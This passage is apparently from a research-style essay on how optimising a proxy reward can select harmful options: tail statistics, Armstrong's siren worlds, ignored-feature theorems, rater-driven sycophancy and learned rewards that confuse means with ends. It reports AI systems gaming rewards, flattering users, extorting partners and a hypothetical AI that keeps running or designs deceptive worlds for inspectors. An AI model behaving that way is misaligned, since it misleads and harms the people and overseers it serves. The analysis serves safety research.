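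A hidden penalty also doesn't always stretch the distribution. Suppose each harmful option's return equals an ordinary return plus an independent, bounded amount C, the penalty that the AI overlooks. Adding C raises both the mean and the spread, which is how Beale and colleagues justify a positive Δ and γ. With exponential returns that average 1, the odds ratio tends to the average of exp(C), a finite number. With Pareto returns it tends to 1, so harmful options lose their advantage at the extremes. The conclusion holds unchanged only for normal returns. For the other two distributions, the mean and standard deviation of each group are not enough to predict the result of a large search.

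### How large a search has to be

The limits describe infinitely large searches, and real searches can behave quite differently. This table gives the chance of a harmful choice when 1% of options are harmful.

| Options compared | Normal, Δ = 0.5, γ = 0 | Normal, Δ = 0, γ = 0.5 | Exponential, Δ = 0, γ = 0.5 | Pareto with ν = 7, Δ = 0, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 4% | 15% |
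| 10,000 | 6% | 42% | 17% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 97% | 53% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |

When returns are normal and harmful options have only a mean advantage, the probability of a harmful choice approaches 1 so slowly that the limit has little practical meaning. It passes one half only after about 10²⁰ draws. The odds ratio in this column rises from about 6 to 10 between ten thousand and a million draws, which fits Beale and colleagues' finding that it grows roughly as log S for normal returns. With the spread advantage, it rises from about 70 to several thousand over the same range.

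Of the four columns, the Pareto column has the lowest limit but the highest risk in a search of 100 options, so the limit alone can be misleading about the risk in a small search. The Pareto risk is high partly because a stretch of 1.5 also raises the average Pareto return by about three standard deviations, so the advantage is not the same size in every column.

As the search grows, the chance of harm can also rise above its limit before falling back. Beale and colleagues show this for Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with ν = 12. If 10% of options are harmful and their only advantage is Δ = 0.5, the limit is 10%, the same as for a random pick. But the chance of a harmful choice first rises to just over 20%, at a few hundred options, and is still about 13% at ten billion. Gui and colleagues explain why it falls back so slowly. With Student's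 t errors, the remaining effect shrinks like N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of draws, so halving it when ν = 12 takes about 4,000 times as many draws.

### A changing harmful share and near-duplicate options

Beale and colleagues hold η fixed as the search grows. This is natural if a larger search just means more draws from the same base distribution, but less so if developers add new kinds of options, which may be safer or more dangerous than the old ones.

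With a spread advantage and normal returns, a fall in the harmful share η may not reduce the risk much. With γ = 0.5, a harmful choice is about as likely as a harmless one when roughly a thousand options in a million are harmful. In a search of a trillion options, the same is true when about 600,000 are harmful, which is less than one in a million. The harmful share is more than a thousand times smaller in the larger search, but the risk is about the same. With Pareto returns, the odds ratio stays bounded, so the chance of a harmful choice shrinks to zero along with η.

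The independence assumption is more obviously false. Changing an insurance price by a penny creates a new strategy with almost the same return. Beale and colleagues accept that neighbouring strategies often have similar returns and that a full answer would need a model of how returns vary over the whole strategy space. Suppose a million options consist of 10,000 groups of 100 near-identical ones, with each group either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. The search then effectively compares 10,000 options. With normal returns and γ = 0.5, the chance of a harmful choice is 42% instead of 97%.

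Duplicates change the effective harmful share if they are more common in one group. Ten thousand harmful options that are all variants of 100 schemes amount to only 100 real chances for a harmful option to be selected. If the harmless options are mostly variants of a few conventional plans, while every harmful scheme is different, the simple count understates the risk. Many optimisers also improve promising options step by step instead of drawing at random, so what they find depends on where they start and which options they can reach from there. The model applies to such a search only if the results resemble the best of many random draws.

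### Estimating the harmful share from the top of the ranking

Human checks of the highest-scoring options can also yield a rough estimate of η. Beale and colleagues propose that people inspect the k strategies with the highest apparent returns in a large sample. If a fraction p̂ of these turns out to be harmful, rearranging the definition of the odds ratio gives an estimate of the harmful share in the whole population:

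estimated η = p̂ / [(1 − p̂) × Υ + p̂]

If inspectors find 15 harmful strategies in the top 100 and Υ is 17, the estimate is about 1%. Random error in the count matters fairly little here, since a count of 8 would give 0.5% and a count of 22 would give 1.6%.

The value of Υ is a much larger source of error. Calculating it requires γ and the tail index. Beale and colleagues recommend inspecting another small subset to help estimate the group differences, but the tail index is harder to estimate. The standard-error formula in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* gives an error of about 0.11 for an estimate of 1/ν from the top 100 returns. If the true ν is 7, one standard error either way gives a range from ν = 4 to ν = 35. With γ = 0.5, the corresponding odds ratios range from about 5 to over a million.

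Estimating η is also harder outside the Pareto case, because the odds ratio for the top k differs from the one for the single best option. With 10,000 options, normal returns, γ = 0.5 and η = 1%, about 6% of the top 100 are harmful, while the single best is harmful 42% of the time, an odds ratio of about 73. Putting 6% and 73 into the formula gives an estimated η of 0.09%, less than a tenth of the true share.

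Beale and colleagues advise against relying heavily on precise estimates. Their stronger argument for inspecting the top-ranked strategies is that this finds the harmful ones an AI is most likely to choose, without requiring an estimate of η. Developers can then see what kinds of harm the objective leaves out and change the search to exclude them. The method assumes that a careful inspector can recognise a harmful option.

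### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

That assumption fails if the best-scoring options are the ones that look best to the inspector. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a malicious AI that designs possible future worlds for people to inspect and approve. The AI would look for a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive on inspection but contains terrible suffering that the inspectors miss. A future world is vastly more complicated than any set of checks, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide things.

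Armstrong then considers a search with no malicious AI involved. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will include them, even though nobody designed them. He grants that good worlds may outnumber them, since it is presumably easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and conceal it. So he adds a second category, marketing worlds, which score extremely well on the inspectors' checks because everything in them serves that purpose. They contain no deliberate evil, but they may be terrible in every respect that the checks do not cover. In his example, a world of puppets whose behaviour an AI fully controls can score higher than a world of independent, happy people on any measure of how happy people appear.

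If a harmful option always beats every harmless one, the optimiser picks a harmful option whenever it draws at least one:

chance of a harmful choice = 1 − (1 − η)^S

This is the worst possible case for best-of-N, because the optimiser cannot pick a harmful option that it never draws. If one option in a million is a siren, a search of 1,000 options picks a siren 0.1% of the time, a search of a million 63% of the time, and a search of ten million almost always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where an exploit's base probability and the number of draws limit the chance that best-of-N finds it. The formula also guarantees that the chance of a harmful choice is never more than S × η, whatever the tails or correlations. A similar bound underlies quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of options.

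Armstrong's remedy is to search less. For illustration, he supposes that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search of 10¹⁰² random worlds would contain about 100 acceptable ones and have a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of containing a siren. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable-looking world instead of the best of a batch, and Armstrong agreed that this works better. With the same numbers, the chance of a siren falls to about 10⁻²⁰, and it does not grow if the search takes longer.

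Both remedies rely on bad worlds being rare among those that pass inspection. Another reader doubted this, because if an AI's makers got its design slightly wrong, the future shaped by this almost-friendly AI could look acceptable and still be as bad as a siren world. Such futures might well be more common than those with a truly friendly AI. If they outnumber good worlds by ten to one among those that pass, taking the first acceptable world means choosing a bad one about 91% of the time.

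### Does the best-looking option have to be bad?

One reader accepted that the world that looks best to the inspectors is unlikely to be the best one, but denied that this makes it worse than a typical acceptable world. If appearance and true value are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking world is on average as good as a random acceptable one. Since the inspectors designed their assessment to estimate true value, the best-looking world should normally be better than that.

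The reader's logic is right, but it requires more than the absence of correlation the reader describes. Among the ten options earlier, the harmful ones had rewards of 1 and 10, so harm had zero correlation with reward, yet the best-scoring option was harmful. The argument holds only if average value stays level or rises all the way to the highest values of B. The claim that B is our best estimate has the same weakness. If B were the true expected value of a world given everything the inspectors can see, the world with the highest B would be their best available choice. But B would then have to allow correctly for manipulation in worlds far more persuasive than any people have ever judged.

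Armstrong needs an extra assumption too, because siren worlds can exist without being likely to win the search. Suppose good worlds outnumber manipulative ones by 10,000 to 1, and how good the worlds look is normally distributed within each group. If the two distributions are the same, the best-looking world is manipulative about once in 10,000 searches, however large the search. If manipulative worlds have the same average appearance but a 50% larger standard deviation, the best-looking world is more likely than not to be manipulative once the search exceeds about 90 million worlds. The disagreement is therefore about whether manipulation gives an advantage at the very top of the range of appearances. The puppet example is a reason to think it does, since a world that is free to fake happiness can adjust appearances in ways that a world of independent people cannot.

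Armstrong also argues that resources are finite, so maximising a specified good can eliminate an unspecified one. A world with as many bananas as possible, for example, probably contains no apples. Another reader objected that many of the things people value come together. Engineers who optimise a car for speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic even if they forget to list aerodynamics as a goal. Similarly, a society optimised for education, freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would probably have little crime. Armstrong replied that even if some worlds are good in both specified and unspecified respects, the world that is best in the specified ones may not be good in the others.

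Both examples are plausible, but neither settles what happens in general. An omitted feature can improve under optimisation when the specified goal depends on it, as with the car, or disappear when it competes with that goal for the same resources, as with the bananas. To predict the effect of a large search, each side has to say which relation holds among the very best-looking options, and the discussion offers examples of both rather than evidence for either.

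Armstrong also proposes restricting the search to realistic choices, such as 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, which produce only about 33 million possible worlds. He thinks so few worlds are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions creates an AI that optimises for passing inspection. With the invented numbers above, though, a search of 33 million random worlds would pick a manipulative one about a third of the time. Whether a search is small enough to avoid harmful options depends on how rare they are and how large their advantage is.

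Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether the lesson was to model our uncertainty about our own preferences carefully, rather than to avoid optimisation. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful for the errors that remain.

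## Why harm and reward become correlated

A positive covariance between reward and harm predicts that weak optimisation will increase harm, but it does not explain why better-scoring options are more harmful. Whether selecting for one property reduces or increases another depends on what an option has to give up to score well. In the discussion of siren worlds, Armstrong gave an example in which bananas took the place of apples, while a reader gave the example of a fast car that became aerodynamic without anyone asking for it. Competition for resources, missing penalties, biased raters and rewards for intermediate steps can each link harm to reward, but only under certain conditions.

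### Competition for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features that people care about. People want more of every feature, but raising any feature uses resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a limit. Each feature has a lowest possible level. The proxy counts some of the features and ignores the rest.

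Their first theorem is that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every ignored feature is at its lowest possible level there. If an ignored feature were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a counted feature would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

This is a precise version of Russell's claim about omitted variables, with the added detail that they go to their minimum. If hidden harm is the shortfall in the ignored features, full optimisation maximises harm, whatever the correlation between reward and harm across ordinary options.

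The theorem requires that lowering an ignored feature always makes it possible to raise a counted one. The car breaks this condition, because making it less aerodynamic does not make it faster. The proxy must also always favour more of what it counts, so the theorem does not cover an AI whose goal is to have exactly 15 widgets. Where the conditions hold, the problem resembles one in economics, in which an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can only partly observe. Marklund and colleagues draw this connection in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

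### When losing the ignored features makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the gains in the features the proxy counts could be worth the losses in those it ignores. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good, ignoring the lower limits on features, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an ignored feature can fall low enough.

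Diminishing returns are a typical reason harm and reward become correlated. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a content recommender's reward includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Shifting resources to the rewarded features is worthwhile at first, but each further shift improves them less and harms the omitted features more, until the losses outweigh the gains.

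Neth shows with a small example that Compactness is too weak. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and true value is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of about 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting state is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the starting state is (2, 2).

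Beauty disappears in both cases, so optimisation drifts toward harm in both, but people end up worse off overall only in the first. Compactness holds in both cases, but it guarantees an overall loss only if beauty can fall far enough. For example, if beauty's lower limit were −10 instead of 0, the final true value would be about −5.7.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that is bounded below. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every state that the available resources allow is at least that good, and the set of these states is unbounded if we ignore the lower bounds on features. But optimising the proxy can still do damage when value is bounded below. Neth transforms true value in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness now fails, but optimising the proxy leads to the same state, which is still worse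 than (3, 3).

In another of Neth's examples, maximising the proxy also maximises true value. States are feasible if x + y is at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Both are highest at x = 0 and y = 5. The ignored feature, x, falls to its minimum, as the theorem implies, but each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much true value. If the proxy were x instead, maximising it would lead to x = 5 and y = 0, where true value is 5 rather than 10.

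Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. Minimal Balance holds when every feasible state with the highest possible true value has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot reach the best state. Actual Balance holds when some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

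Minimal Balance holds in the happiness and beauty example wherever one starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a true value above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Neth also measures the loss. Optimising the proxy yields about 2.4 less true value than the best feasible state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to find out what true value is and optimise it directly. Compared with the starting point, optimising the proxy lowers true value by 1.75 from (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2).

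Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the theorem already shows that the ignored features end at their minimum and the condition adds that such states are worse than the present. But people can judge whether the condition holds without putting a number on value. A university department that rewards publication counts need only ask whether any number of papers could make up for a complete loss of significance. Neth stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the losses begin.

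Adding the missing features to the reward helps only if their weights are roughly right. If the proxy in Neth's example gave beauty a tenth of its true weight, optimisation would end at a true value of about 5.05, which is better than 4.25 but still worse than the starting point of (3, 3). *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies like this, which include everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. In its example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may spend its whole budget on making as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

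Cross and colleagues prove that the danger depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can improve without another getting worse. If people consider some state on the frontier terrible, there is a proxy of this kind that leads to it. They prove only that such a proxy exists, and acknowledge that they do not show how likely training is to produce one.

### A trade-off that ordinary options hide

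On the frontier, more of one feature means less of another, but most options may be far from it. A competent plan can be better than a careless one in every respect. Such differences in quality raise the correlation between two good features, while competition for resources lowers it, and the two effects can cancel exactly.

Suppose each option turns effort into speed and safety, and the total effort varies uniformly across options from 0 to 10 units. The reward counts only speed. One option in eight puts all its effort into speed, one in eight puts it all into safety, and the rest split it equally. Speed and safety are then uncorrelated.

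| Selection | Average speed | Average safety | Total if safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Best-of-2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 9.2 |

Among options with speeds between 0 and 5, average safety rises with speed, because both reflect effort. An option that splits its effort equally cannot exceed a speed of 5, so every option faster than that has no safety. Only about 6% of options are that fast. Best-of-2 makes outcomes slightly safer, while best-of-100 removes almost all the safety.

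A tester who measured the correlation would see no sign of a trade-off, and mild optimisation would bring a small improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers should validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face.

### Penalties missing from the reward

Competition for resources makes harm a by-product of pursuing something else. Harm can also be profitable in itself, as when an insurer overcharges customers who are unlikely to shop around. Beale and colleagues argue that harmful strategies have an advantage of this kind, and they assume it when they calculate the odds ratio for those strategies.

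They write a strategy's true return as its apparent return, minus the expected penalty for harm, plus an error term for everything else the AI mispredicts. They assume that true returns, excluding the error term, have the same distribution for harmful and harmless strategies. The AI does not see the penalty, so the apparent returns of harmful strategies must be higher, on average, by the average penalty.

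The arithmetic is correct, but the premise already implies that harm is rewarded. A true return is what remains after the penalty, so if harmful strategies have the same average true return as harmless ones, their average return before penalties must be higher by exactly the average penalty. The table shows what happens without this premise when harmless strategies return 10 on average and the average penalty is 4.

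| What harm adds before the penalty | Apparent return of harmful strategies | True return | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as the premise requires | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | +1 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| −2 | 8 | 4 | −2 |

In the third row, the AI overlooks a penalty of 4 and still has no tendency to choose harmful strategies. Leaving a penalty out of the reward removes a reason to avoid harm without creating a reason to seek it. Harmful strategies also need not have the larger spread of apparent returns that Beale and colleagues assume, since harm that doesn't affect those returns doesn't make them vary more.

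The premise could hold if regulators set penalties that just cancel the gains from misconduct, or if companies have already discarded the strategies that do badly after penalties. It is less plausible for strategies drawn at random. For example, a pricing rule that overcharges people with a certain surname may send them to a competitor.

Beale and colleagues cite more than $276 billion in penalties for bank misconduct, including $62 billion for payment protection insurance. These figures show that penalties can be very large. They are weaker evidence that harmful strategies usually look more profitable, because banks pay penalties only for strategies they adopted, and presumably adopted those that looked profitable.

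A better argument starts from a remark by Beale and colleagues in the 2019 preprint that one could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. If so, the most profitable strategy must be unethical, even if most unethical strategies are bad for business. Suppose there are ten ethical strategies with returns of 1 to 10, and each has one harmful variant that earns 0.5 more and 19 that earn 2 less. Harmful strategies then earn about 1.9 less on average, so harm and return have a negative covariance, but the top strategy, with a return of 10.5, is harmful.

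The tweaking argument applies only if the optimiser is strong enough to find the profitable variants. It also has exceptions, such as a business whose profits depend on customers' trust. A company that can recognise harmful strategies can check whether harm and reward are correlated in its own case by comparing the apparent returns of harmful and harmless strategies.

The model defines harm by the risk of a penalty, so it also leaves out damage to people who will never find out or who cannot retaliate. Such damage can still raise profits, and the missing-penalty argument does not cover it.

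### Raters who prefer the harmful answer

When a reward model learns from human comparisons, the raters can cause the correlation. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly what kind of rater bias gives sycophantic replies a higher average reward.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers one reply to another depend only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. With unlimited data, and raters who fit the model, the learned difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds. Comparing two agreeing replies says nothing directly about whether agreement earns more than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, which consist of one reply that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply, the mixed-pair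 bias statistic is:

B = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs

The proof of Theorem 4 shows that the reward gap equals B if the raters' preferences fit the model. Weak optimisation then makes sycophancy more common on prompts where B is positive and less common where it is negative.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are ordinary, and raters prefer each of them to a typical correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so absurd that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. The log odds are about 0.41 for the ordinary replies and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so B is about −0.09, because the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative however large the majority is.

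Stronger optimisation reverses the result in this example. Suppose all corrections have the same reward. Ordinary agreeing replies score above them, and reweighting soon makes the absurd agreeing replies irrelevant. Sycophancy falls only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, the odds of agreement are about 35% higher than before optimisation. Here the majority preference, not B, correctly predicts the effect of stronger optimisation.

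Careless rating can also change the sign of B. If the raters in this example choose at random in a fifth of their comparisons, the 60% preference falls to 58% and the 1% preference rises to 10.8%. The log odds for the absurd replies shrink from −4.6 to −2.1, and B rises to about +0.08. The random choices favour neither side, but they make the raters' dislike of the absurd replies look weaker, and only that dislike had kept the average reward for agreement down.

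Real preferences never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. For example, raters may prefer one reply to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. Theorem 5 allows for such misfits:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and δ = 0.1, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. Raters meet this threshold if they prefer agreement 56% of the time in every mixed pair. With δ = 0.01, B must exceed 2.02, so they would have to prefer agreement about 88% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weak when raters are nearly unanimous about some pairs. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample with four replies in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

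Raters might favour agreement because supportive replies feel kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception and honestly judge the agreeing reply to be correct.

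If the second reason is important, bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that collecting ratings from other people would produce less sycophantic models, but do not test this. Independent raters can still share common misconceptions, so using them would help most with errors specific to the user.

### Rewards that treat means as ends

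Raters who think ahead can also mislead a reward model, even if they have no bias toward falsehood. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI that wrongly assumes the first will keep serving vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how mistaking a means for an end in this way can turn a useful reward into a very harmful one.

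The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. People who compare short clips of behaviour tend to favour clips that end in a promising position, but the usual learning method assumes they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips show single steps from the same starting state, and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

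Their central example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or take one more step to the goal, where it earns M points and returns to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 1,000. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose also that a learned reward wrongly gives 50 points for each step in the intermediate state. Under this learned reward, an agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns about 10.3 points per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 50. Staying there forever therefore scores higher on the learned reward, but it loses 1 point per step on the true reward, the worst average possible in this environment.

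With these numbers, the agent gets stuck if the learned reward gives the intermediate state more than about 10 points, which is only 1% of the reward for the goal. A learned reward weighted about 99% on true reward and 1% on value would already exceed this. If the learned reward is pure value, the agent gets stuck whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.01 here. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so this covers nearly every such case.

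Ordinary behaviour would not reveal the problem. Among agents that always continue to the goal, those that reach the intermediate state more often also reach the goal more often, so the learned reward ranks them correctly. It fails only for agents that linger in the intermediate state, and these may be rare before optimisation.

Marklund and colleagues find this failure likely in environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but poor reward are easy to revisit. The arcade game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder instead of finishing the level.

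The other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because a cured patient leaves, the AI could earn more reward by arranging endless one-minute successes than by curing the patient. Similarly, an AI rewarded for taking steps towards shutting down could have a reason to keep running so that it can take more of them.

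Developers often reward progress deliberately because it speeds up learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a method for doing this without changing which policies are best. It rewards an agent for moving towards the goal and penalises it for moving away, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The agent in the three-state example gets stuck because it is rewarded for being in a promising position, however long it stays there.

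The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real learned rewards. They leave it to future work to find out how often real environments have the two features and how much damage results.

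## When stronger optimisation reduces harm

Harm can also fall as reward rises, so that the options with the highest reward are the least harmful. For example, a driver who crashes does not reach the destination, and a trader who cheats may lose every later sale. Stronger optimisation for reward then reduces harm, even if the reward doesn't measure it. The conditional harm curve, E[H | R = r], shows when this is guaranteed.

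### A curve that never rises

If the average harm of options never rises with their reward, then any optimisation that multiplies each option's probability by an increasing function of its reward will lower expected harm or leave it unchanged.

To prove this, let h(r) be the height of the curve at reward r, and let w(r) be the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of an option with that reward. The factor averages 1 under the base distribution, so:

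change in expected harm = Cov(h(R), w(R))

Now draw two options independently from the base distribution, with rewards R and R′. The one with the higher reward has at least as large a factor and at most as much expected harm. For every possible pair, therefore:

[h(R) − h(R′)] × [w(R) − w(R′)] ≤ 0

Multiplying out the left side and averaging over all pairs gives 2 × Cov(h(R), w(R)), so the covariance cannot be positive.

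The guarantee covers best-of-N, exponential reweighting and a random pick from the best-scoring fraction. It also covers every further increase in strength. For example, raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the probabilities by another increasing function, exp(R), and leaves the curve unchanged, so harm cannot rise as β increases.

The correlation between reward and harm is negative whenever the curve falls throughout, but it can also be negative when part of the curve rises. Suppose 1% of options are harmful, with normally distributed rewards that average −0.5, compared with 0 for harmless options. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of harm by 0.61, so the curve falls throughout. Exponential reweighting with β = 2 then cuts the rate of harm from 1% to 0.37%. The correlation is about −0.05 both here and in the earlier example where harmful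 rewards had a standard deviation of 2, but there the same β raised the rate of harm to 60%.

A weaker condition is enough to keep harm from exceeding its base level. At every threshold, the options that score above it must be no more harmful on average than all options together. This is enough because any increasing function can be built up from steps at different thresholds. Suppose ten equally likely options have rewards 1 to 10, and the harmful ones have rewards 1, 2 and 6. A random pick is harmful 30% of the time, a pick from the best eight 12.5%, a pick from the best five 20%, and a pick from the best four 0%. Harm never exceeds 30%, but it rises between the best eight and the best five.

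A sample can't show how harm varies with reward above the highest reward it contains, so confidence that stronger optimisation will reduce harm has to come from knowing a mechanism by which harm lowers reward.

### Harm that destroys the payoff

In many driving simulators, a collision ends the run. *ReBound* (2026) gives the return in this case as the discounted sum of rewards up to the first collision, so a car that crashes loses all the reward it would have received afterwards, and no separate penalty for crashing is needed.

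This deterrent is stronger when there is more left to lose. Suppose a risky manoeuvre gains g points and has probability p of causing a crash when V points are still to be earned. The manoeuvre raises the expected total if g is greater than p × V. With a 1% risk, it has to gain more than 1 point when 100 points remain, but only more than 0.05 when 5 remain. Discounting also weakens the deterrent. If each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, earning 1 point per step forever, starting from the next step, is worth only 9 points now.

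The deterrent can even become an incentive to crash. If a car loses 1 point per step and is 50 steps from a goal worth 20 points, it loses a net 30 points by finishing the run and nothing by crashing immediately. The car also loses the same amount whether it hits a bollard or a pedestrian, and it loses nothing by forcing another car off the road if the simulator doesn't count that as a collision.

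In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system with a reward of this type. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the run. They tested it on 36 simulated routes, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. When they increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples, average route completion rose from 63% to 82%. The driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, rose from 31 to 64.

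Dividing the average score by average completion gives a rough infraction factor, which improved from 0.49 to 0.78. The cars therefore seem to have committed fewer or milder infractions even though they drove further. But this factor is not a collision rate, and the researchers also increased the number of samples used in each update. The reward also accounted for some harm, with a 1-point penalty for collisions and red-light violations and a reduction in the points earned while speeding. However, a car that crashed early in the route lost far more from the points it could no longer earn than from the penalty.

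Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave each simulated driver a random collision penalty weight between 0 and 1, and ended a driver's run after a collision with another vehicle only if the weight was at least 0.5. Some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignored them. Because the weight also determined whether a collision ended the run, the two effects cannot be separated, but the results show that rewarding progress does not produce careful driving when collisions have little effect on the driver's reward.

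Harm can also reduce the reward without ending the run. In the grid game Whisky & Gold, drinking whisky gives a small reward but makes the player's later moves erratic, so reaching the gold takes longer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet play several such games and reflect only on its rewards between rounds. After one round of reflection, the model had learned to avoid the whisky. Its reward in this game rose from 1 to 44, a hidden score measuring what the designers wanted rose from −4 to 44, and the number of danger warnings fell from 3 to 0.

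The same study presents another game, Boat Race, as its most striking case of reward-only optimisation making an agent less safe. The hidden score fell from 20 to −10 in two rounds, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. The optimisation had failed, so the result is not evidence that optimising for reward raises harm.

### Harm that others can punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs under which defecting raises a player's score by 1 point and lowers the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Defecting, the harmful choice, therefore always earns more in a single round.

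Repeating the game can reverse this. Suppose the partner notices each defection with probability q and answers it with one defection in the next round. Each defection then gains the player 1 point and loses them an average of 2q points, so it raises their total only if the partner notices less than half of the time. Defecting in the last round always raises the total, because no punishment can follow. Defection also raises the reward when the punishment comes after the period that the reward covers, or when the victim is an outsider who cannot respond.

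Weis and colleagues trained neural networks on games of 100 rounds and rewarded each network only for its own payoff. In half of the games the opponent was another learning network, and in the other half it was a simple fixed strategy chosen at random. The networks were not told which kind they faced. Averaged over ten runs, they converged on cooperation with both training algorithms, one of which repeatedly applies exponential reweighting to estimates of future payoff.

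The result depended on the mix of opponents. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the networks whom they were playing, the networks ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues explain that facing unknown opponents teaches a network to adapt during the game. Another network can exploit this by making cooperation the best response to its own play. When both networks do this, they push each other towards cooperation.

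Optimisation reduced harm mainly towards partners who could make harm unprofitable. Partway through training, the networks often defected against fixed strategies that did not retaliate. In a separate test, a new network trained against a frozen, adaptive one learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the points. The theorem about falling curves gives no guarantee here, because each network's curve shifts as its partners learn.

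### How much a violation has to cost

Frequent punishment is not enough if each punishment is mild. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out how frequency and severity combine in a model of selection among copies of an AI agent. In each generation, every copy either completes a task by breaking a rule or keeps the rule and leaves the task undone. The environment then rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. In the basic model, only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

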